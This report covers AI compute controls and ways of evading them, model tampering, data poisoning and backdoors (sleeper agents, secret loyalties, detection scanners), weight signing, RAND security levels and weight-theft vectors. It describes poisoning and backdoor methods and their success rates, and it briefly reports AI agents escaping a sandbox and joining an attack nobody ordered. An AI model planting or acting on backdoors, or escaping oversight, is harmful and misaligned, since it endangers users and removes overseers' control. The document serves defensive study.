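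Newer methods require less communication between sites. In the DiLoCo family of methods, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compress the changes to their weights, exchange and average them, and continue from the result. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way in *Covenant-72B*. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200s and alternated between 20 minutes of training (30 steps) and about 70 seconds of communication. Compression reduced the data they sent more than 146-fold.

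Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, instead divided the model itself among the participants, so that nobody held all of the weights. Their Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, which came and went throughout the run. These and two earlier runs compare as follows, with compute from the 6ND rule:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Efficiency |
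|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Computing 82 per cent of the time |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63 per cent of an H100 cluster's |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5 per cent of the time |

The efficiency figures are not directly comparable. Those for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B exclude any efficiency lost when copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, whereas the figure for Pluralis-8B measures how much text the run processed relative to the hardware it used. A larger model may already exist. Macrocosmos's *Orion-100B* announces distributed pre-training at the 100-billion-parameter scale, but parameter count alone does not determine how much compute a training run uses.

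Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which the draft agreement would prohibit training, and 1/75 of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the example run. It performs about as well as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. Distributed training is therefore well behind the frontier, but the draft agreement's limits are also set far below frontier levels.

Rahman simulated a developer that hides its chips at sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, connected at 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to about two years. The last column below gives the compute that one well-designed cluster would need to produce an equally good model:

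| Compute target | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Evasion is cheap for a training run at the draft agreement's limit but very expensive for one at the American threshold. The small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. In the most expensive case, the developer would use 10^26 FLOP to get a model that efficient training could produce with about a fifth as much.

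Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to thousands of sites. He also assumes that the developer has as much good text as it needs. Covenant-72B, which came out after he first built the simulator, did better than he had assumed in several respects, but it used only 20 sites at a time. The result for 10^24 FLOP is much more reliable than the one for 10^26.

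Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft agreement. To help close this gap, he would require owners to register clusters by memory as well as speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s count as just under 16 H100s by speed but have three times the memory of 16 H100s, which makes them well suited to this kind of evasion. He also recommends chip registries, since a distributed run needs more chips in total, and rewards for whistleblowers. He has little hope for monitoring internet traffic, because each site could operate with less than 40 megabits per second, well below the average American household's download speed of about 310.

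Consumer graphics cards are difficult to cover with either registries or searches. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and tracking every gaming computer would intrude on millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. Training on these cards at the scale of Pluralis-8B does not reach any existing compute threshold. A regulator would have to reconsider the cards if a dangerous capability came to require only 10^22 FLOP.

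### Chips made in China

Tracking new chips works only if every factory takes part, and the most important factories that might not are in China. They can already make 7-nanometre-class chips with older ASML machines, though China does not yet make its own high-bandwidth memory in volume.

In Rahman's simulator, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60 per cent of an H100's speed and costs about the same, at $26,000 compared with $25,000. The older 910B has about a third of the H100's speed and costs $16,000. A Chinese developer can therefore build a large cluster from Huawei's chips but pays considerably more for the same computing power. Some of these chips may contain dies that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC, so counting Ascend chips would overstate what Chinese factories can make.

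The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China are about 6 per cent of the world total. The figure counts chips by ownership, not Chinese production. A tenth of them would still fill 11 data centres the size of the one in the example.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to hide today. Under a treaty, the difficulty would therefore be getting Beijing to let inspectors count the chips made in China. Without a treaty, the United States can restrict the machines and memory that Chinese factories buy, but it has no right to inspect the chips they make.

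### How much time the controls buy

Supporters of compute controls can reply that a hidden project would still be far behind the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If g is 3, a leading developer gains 15-fold a year from more compute and better methods together, while a hidden cluster of fixed size gains only threefold. Controls would then keep the most capable models in a few large, visible data centres, where governments and developers could study new dangers before they spread.

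Suppose the frontier developer uses R times as much compute as the hidden project can. The hidden project will match today's frontier after

t = ln R / ln g

years. For R = 100, that is 4.2 years at g = 3 and 2.6 years at g = 6. The estimate is crude, since it assumes that the hidden project learns every new method at once, but it shows that a hundredfold advantage in hardware buys years rather than decades.

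This reply is weaker for a treaty that halts frontier development. If every legal developer stopped at 10^24 FLOP, a hidden run of 10^25 could produce the most capable new model in the world. But a successful treaty should also slow research. Rahman assumes that software would then improve by only 50 per cent a year, a figure he chose after corresponding with the people who wrote the draft. At that rate (g = 1.5), a hundredfold advantage lasts more than 11 years. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on its limits on research, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

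Delays in building the controls reduce the time they can provide. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would not be widespread before mid-2032, even if a company started work in January 2027. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP in January 2027 would by then require about 2.4 × 10^22, which 24 of today's H100s could perform in a month.

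Critics of restriction draw the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. If small groups will have a dangerous capability within reach in a few years anyway, these critics would put the effort into resilience, or making society harder to harm. Software companies can repair flaws, DNA suppliers can screen orders, and hospitals can prepare for outbreaks. These measures protect against everyone who has the capability, including people who stole a model or downloaded it lawfully, and they do not require anyone to find a hidden data centre.

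Building resilience also takes time. The Brotli flaw that helped OpenAI's agents escape their sandbox still exposed users months after the program's developers had fixed it. A defender must also protect every important system, because an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. Preparing vaccines and protective equipment for an engineered pathogen might take longer than the 2.6 years in the faster case above. Better patching would do little about a powerful model that its own developer could not control.

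Early access to frontier models helps defenders most if others have to wait for the same abilities. This is a reason to combine controls with resilience, and to aim the controls at the largest clusters, where they are easiest to enforce. A government that restricted compute without building resilience would face the same danger a few years later, with less warning of who posed it.

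## Protecting training data, code and weights against tampering

Controls on compute affect who can build a powerful model, but they do not stop somebody from secretly altering one. Security engineers distinguish secrecy (nobody has copied the model) from integrity (nobody has tampered with it). Copying the example model's 800 GB of weights breaches secrecy but leaves the original intact. Limits on outgoing data would not stop a saboteur, who can change the weights without taking anything out of the building.

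*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) counts any "secret or unauthorized" modification as a breach. This would include a change that a chief executive has the authority to make but makes in secret. They argue that integrity has received less attention than theft, for which RAND has defined security levels. Damage from tampering can outlast the model. If a company discovers that its coding model has been inserting security flaws for nine months, replacing the model does not repair the software it wrote.

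### Where someone could interfere

The opportunities depend on the stage of development and on who the attacker is:

| | Outsider | Insider | Compromised supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishes text that the developer later collects | Adds files or weakens the filters | Delivers altered data |
| Training code | Has to break in first | Submits a harmful change that looks routine | Alters a software library that the developer uses |
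| Reward signals | Rates answers dishonestly as a user | Changes how the system scores answers | Supplies false ratings or a rigged test environment |
| Checkpoints | Has to break in first | Replaces one with a separately trained file | Replaces one in rented storage |
| Weights in use | Offers an altered copy of an open model | Points the servers to another file | Alters the file on a hosting site |

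Banerjee and Aarne consider the main danger to be data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that teach the model something its developer did not intend. Outsiders can poison pre-training data because much of it comes from the public web. Later training mostly uses private data, so an attacker usually needs inside access. But an insider can also study the data filters and write examples that pass them.

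Crude damage to the weights is easier to notice. If someone adds random noise to a checkpoint, its error rate will be much higher than the one in the developer's logs. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a working but poisoned model and replaces the real one with it.

They also describe an apparent case of poisoning from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on it, which gave users a way to bypass the model's safety rules.

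### The 250-document experiment

Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the example run, that would be 15 billion tokens, which hardly anyone could plant unnoticed.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, randomly mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave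 normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data for a model with 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

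If 250 documents were also enough for the example model, one token in 36 million would be poisoned. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the training data contains 15 billion documents. An inspector who read a million of them at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250.

However, the example model is 30 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages of training. In a separate test, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

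Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get documents into the training data than to write enough of them.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

Later experiments have filled some of these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data and then trained the models into agents with clean data only. The table shows the share of prompts for which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts:

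| Model size | Trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Rare trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 4 billion | 92.7 per cent | 10.5 per cent |

The backdoor therefore survived clean training and was stronger in larger models. Standard tests did not reveal it, because after pre-training the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on average, compared with 58.3 for a clean one.

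But the 0.1 per cent in this experiment is roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 in a single training run, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. They did not test the ordinary trigger with so few documents. Their experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant a harmful action in a finished agent. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the absolute number of examples also determines success when an attacker poisons an agent's fine-tuning, but that attacker needs access to a later stage of training, which is usually private.

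Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public web comments would reach the training data. They simulated this on copies of web pages, without posting anything. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters:

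0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. That is a lot of work for one person but feasible for an organised propaganda campaign. The estimate assumes that an attacker could post on every page with comments. Commercial developers' filters may also be stricter than the public ones Graf and colleagues used.

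Graf and colleagues also found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. They measured a slight preference for one company over another, in models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. Neither result can be safely extrapolated to models a hundred times larger.

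### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Concern about backdoors grew after Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in 2024. They trained models to behave helpfully until a cue appeared in the prompt, such as a particular year, and then to do harm. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training the models on inputs designed to provoke it could teach them to hide it.

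Detection has improved since then. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text. It then tests fragments of that text for signs of a trigger, such as the model ignoring the rest of the prompt or giving unusually predictable answers. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

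The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20 per cent. The test covered models with up to 14 billion parameters and backdoors with a fixed output. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can reach a model only over the internet cannot scan it.

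Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. In one set of experiments, simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was going to misbehave. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated prompts with a trigger from normal ones in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers already knew the triggers, which someone investigating a suspicious model usually doesn't. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can narrow the search for a trigger. On a reconstructed sleeper agent with the trigger word "deployment", the method listed phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor.

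A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model has no backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent still has to run a command, and the operator can limit its permissions or require a person to approve risky steps. Checking actions works less well if the harm comes from subtly bad advice.

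### Records, approvals and rebuilds

Other defences make tampering harder to carry out or easier to trace. A provenance record lists where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and which filters it passed. If investigators discover a poisoned website, they can use these records to identify every model trained on its pages. The checks on training data described earlier can help confirm that a developer used the data it listed, but they do not show whether that data was sound.

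Filtering the data has limits too. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Developers can still give less weight to anonymous web text, though they lose some useful material by doing so.

Under two-person approval, the software blocks any change an engineer makes to the training code, the data filters or the reward system until a second person has reviewed and approved it. An attacker then needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The rule also has to cover which weights the servers load, or an insider could bypass all the earlier reviews by swapping in different weights at the end.

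Reproducible builds protect against a compromised supplier or build server. Engineers build a program from the same source code on two independent machines and compare the results bit by bit. If the results differ, somebody may have tampered with one of the machines. This method works for the training software but is much harder to apply to the weights, because GPU results vary slightly and a full second training run would double the cost. A developer can instead replay selected segments of the run.

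### What a signature proves

Users of a published model can check that they received the right files. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer released a common tool for this, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. Suppose a developer publishes the example model as 200 files of 4 GB each. The check has four steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file, puts the 200 hashes in a list and signs the list.
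2. It links the signature to the developer's identity and can record the signing in a public log.
3. The user downloads the files and the signature, and specifies whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, names the IBM account that must have signed the company's model.
4. The user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature and the identity.

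If an attacker changes a single weight, the hash of that file no longer matches the one on the list. If the attacker also updates the list, its signature becomes invalid. The attacker could sign the new list with another key, but the signer's identity would then be wrong. To pass the check, the attacker would need control of the developer's signing account.

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents had entered the training data a year earlier and given the model a backdoor. The developer would sign the weights without knowing about it, and every user's check would succeed. The signature proves only that the files have not changed since the developer signed them. Google (2023) acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model, and recommended adding signed records of how the developer built it.

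Signing each checkpoint during training would reduce the risk of tampering, because an insider could not swap a file between two stages without breaking the chain of signatures. But most frontier models run on their developers' own servers, so customers have no file to check. An attestation that covered the weights could let an outside auditor confirm which version the servers were running.

### Hidden loyalties

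An insider might want a model that secretly serves a person, company or government. Such a model might give slightly slanted advice whenever a decision affected its beneficiary, rather than only when a prompt contained a fixed trigger phrase.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained simple secretly loyal models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models were meant to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. They did so in about 70 per cent of such conversations, and almost never for a different politician.

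Auditors who could only question the models with prepared prompts never detected the loyalty unless they knew who the beneficiary was. Even then, their best method worked 17 per cent of the time. Inspecting the training data was more effective. Another AI model rated samples of the training conversations for suspicious content and picked out poisoned ones, though less precisely when they were a small share of the total. An independent reviewer should therefore have access to the training data as well as the finished model.

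Insiders are well placed to tamper with a model because they know which systems their colleagues monitor. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. The motive to tamper grows as governments and companies rely more on AI, because one altered model could influence millions of decisions. Companies already shape what their models say about politics and their own products, so colleagues might mistake a covert instruction for an ordinary product decision. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as evidence that executives with little oversight sometimes take such risks.

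Sceptics can reply that those frauds came to light, and that a hidden loyalty would also be hard to keep secret. Someone has to write the training examples, and engineers investigating an odd answer might find those examples. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a simple backdoor needed fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took much longer to teach. The loyalty would also have to survive later training, and the conspirators would have to plant it again in any new model trained from scratch. They would risk prison and the collapse of the company for an influence they could not easily measure, when an executive who wants political influence has safer ways to buy it.

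Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and planning ability to pursue a broad loyalty on their own. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, so their judgement may already underestimate what models can do. A narrow loyalty seems feasible with today's methods. Whether anyone would try depends largely on how many people would have to take part or ignore it, and that number falls as AI systems do more of the work of training their successors. Two-person approval helps only if it also applies to executives and they cannot edit the logs.

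### What the law requires

Few laws address tampering directly. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or their own staff, but lets them choose the measures. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is too general to help anyone trace a poisoned document. The act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, explicitly mention data poisoning.

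Neither law specifically requires signed weights, two-person approval or reproducible builds. Industry groups have published voluntary guidance, including CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Banerjee and Aarne want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary integrity standards, and intelligence agencies to test developers' defences by attacking them. A voluntary standard could become a condition of government contracts, which would give developers a commercial reason to follow it.

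## Protecting weights against theft: attackers and security levels

A thief who copies the example model's 800 GB of weights gets the result of a $50 million training run without owning 10,000 chips or collecting any training text. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the thief would still need chips for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, though an expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. At RAND's estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, a billion tokens of output would cost under $5,000. The developer could not monitor what the thief did with the model or cut off the thief's access.

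A few dozen chips can run one copy of a stolen model, but a state would need a large cluster to serve millions of people or run thousands of copies, so export controls reduce what a thief in China can do with the weights. The thief also lacks the developer's training code, data and experience, and the stolen copy does not improve when the developer releases a better version.

Those gaps matter less if the stolen model can do AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect developers to get a growing share of a frontier model's value from using it for internal research. A thief could use such a model to work on the missing know-how, though its experiments would still need chips.

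### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. Most have already worked against real organisations. They fall into nine groups:

| Group | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the owner has not patched |
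| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Taking a less secure copy of the same data |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distilling the model from its answers |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
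| Supply chain | 3 | Altering software that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing staff |

Strong protection against one group does not make up for weakness against another. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was released. Physical attacks can be cheap too. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

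The experts also estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each vector in a single operation, assuming that the target was an ordinary technology company with basic security. By their estimates, eight vectors were feasible only for the two strongest classes. The estimates date from 2024, before AI agents could find software flaws on their own. RAND warned at the time that they might be too low, because intelligence agencies hide their best methods. An attacker who keeps trying may also be likely to succeed even when each attempt has a low chance. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63 per cent.

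### Five levels of security

Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to one class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; access logs; basic training for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; guarded data centres; rewards for people who report flaws |
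| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Several people approve sensitive operations; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely separate network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

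SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3 the defenders have to assume that the attacker already has some access, either as an employee or through an employee's computer. Staff can then run or study the model only through software that keeps them from handling the weights file. At SL4 the defenders build the most important checks into hardware because they no longer trust ordinary software to perform them.

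RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. For example, some thought a developer could secure its weights only by cutting the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

In 2024, RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible". Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and engineers still had to develop several of the listed measures.

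### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and her colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it, but does not ask them to adopt it now. Security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the first draft, dated March 2026, though according to the acknowledgements this does not imply endorsement.

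The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To resist that attacker, a developer would do its research on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", small groups of machines within the network reserved for jobs that need direct access to the weights, such as training and inference. These machines would reject unsigned code, so a researcher would have to get a new program tested and signed before running it there. AI models could still design and run their own experiments, but on confined machines elsewhere in the network. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop the weights from leaving over the network even if the other defences failed.

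These rules could prevent a developer from training one model at several sites. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and anything too large for its outgoing link has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might, for example, exchange their updates by courier once a day. In the example run, one training step takes about 10 seconds, so roughly 9,000 steps would pass between deliveries. By comparison, the sites that trained Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps.

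The first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The rooms need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings with radio shielding, no windows, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Builders have to plan for most of this before construction. Chip designers likewise have to include security features before the design goes to the factory. A company could decide in summer 2028 to move to SL5 late that year, but only if it already had such a building and such chips.

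Staffing also takes time. The draft sorts every job into five levels of sensitivity and calls for interviews with the candidate and references at the top two. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A private company cannot access the records a government uses for security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company's own vetting can be good enough. If the government does the vetting, it will gain influence over who may work on the most advanced models.

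### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Much of what makes a frontier model good is knowledge of how to train it, which an employee can take without copying any files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to this knowledge, listing 44 attack vectors and defining five "insight security levels". If better algorithms cut the compute needed for training about threefold a year, the rate used in the paper, a rival who obtained one year of a developer's insights could cut the cost of the example run from $50 million to about $17 million and apply the same insights to every later model.

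The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker had a good chance of obtaining such knowledge through people. An engineer may unintentionally reveal a technique in a conference talk or over dinner. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what they need to know about the work. The first two security levels consist mostly of good practice that many developers may already follow. The third adds formal rules on who may see what, and a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, a company might restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

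Compartmentalisation probably slows research more than protecting the weights does. Researchers often make progress by hearing about a colleague's failed experiment, and a company that keeps its teams apart will repeat some of those failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect some developers to choose different security levels for the two assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. But if a state could learn how to build the model itself, protecting only the weights would only delay it.

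### What developers promise and who checks

Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised stricter safeguards, including against theft, if a model passed a certain level of danger. The company put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that this level covers. The list includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It closely resembles the list for RAND's SL3 and leaves out states that develop a new attack specifically to steal the weights.

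Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the third level still applies to all its models and that the company recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The recommendation does not commit Anthropic to reach SL4 by any date.

Google DeepMind aims somewhat lower for the risk that people misuse its models. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the company's April 2026 standard as "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. The framework's previous version reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

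Both companies thus reserve protection against state attackers for more advanced models. That is reasonable if they can add the protection in time, but the SL5 Task Force's account of buildings and chips suggests they cannot add it quickly.

Outsiders have mostly assessed developers' security by checking documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 10 per cent on a criterion requiring a measurable security target for each level of risk, because the company described its target only vaguely. Frontier Risk criticises Google's framework for relying on the company's own judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports, which may give reviewers a closer look at its actual defences. Testing whether a crime syndicate could steal the weights requires someone to attempt it. RAND's benchmark for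 SL3 includes an attempt by an elite outside team with a substantial budget and access to the system's design. No developer has published results from such a test that would let customers or lawmakers compare companies.

The law leaves most of this to the developers. Those who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act are expected to name the attackers that their security should withstand, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. Its duty to report incidents covers the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer that lost a frontier model to a foreign state might not have to report it under that provision.

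On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies to ask whether each could protect its weights from Chinese hackers, how many people had access, and whether it would tell the government about a theft (Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and which jobs it closed to them. Barring employees from jobs by nationality would be easy, but developers would lose researchers who had done nothing wrong, and the ban would not stop an American from stealing weights in return for a bribe.

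Letters from Congress do not oblige a company to answer fully. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures. Both companies replied, but Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had disclosed enough. The Next Web points out that the companies themselves disclosed all of the summer's incidents and that no regulator had caught any.

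### Known thefts

Very few thefts of model weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had given it to approved researchers, and a Mistral model leaked through an early customer in January 2024. In both cases outsiders already had copies, so nobody had to break into the company.

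Proven theft of know-how is easier to find. Early in 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google employee, a Chinese national, of stealing confidential information about the company's AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic say that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have also distilled American models on a large scale.

In letters dated 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and on their defences against such attempts. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports that the companies did not immediately respond to questions about the letters. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click.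 That is an exaggeration as long as China has fewer advanced chips to run a stolen model, but a theft would still save it the cost and time of training one.

Theft may be more common than the short list of known cases suggests. Many of RAND's experts had worked in national security, and they said that the great majority of serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. But the list may also be short because a company that can get much of a model's ability by distilling its answers has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

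### Attackers with agents, and agents as attackers

AI agents make it easier for attackers to look for a way in. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems, which are attractive to attackers because METR tests models before their release. In March one of its researchers put a control panel for AI agents online, and a fault in the program silently switched off the login. An attacker found the panel, asked an agent for the key that gave it access to AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. METR did not notice at first because it was used to heavy traffic from its own tests.

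In May, attackers used agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR thinks they wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished test results, some of them from confidential models. The attackers tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, and an independent researcher reported it first. METR believes neither incident compromised sensitive information. Both show a risk of letting outsiders evaluate models, because each evaluator with special access gives thieves another organisation to attack.

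RAND treated a large supply of previously unknown software flaws as an advantage of state hackers, and its benchmark includes defenses against such attacks at SL4. In September, OpenAI asked its agents to break out of its research environments, and they found several such flaws. If criminals get similarly capable agents, a developer at SL3 may face methods that SL3 does not cover. Developers can use the same agents to repair their own systems, and they usually have the best models first. They keep this advantage only while others don't have the models, which is another reason to protect the weights.

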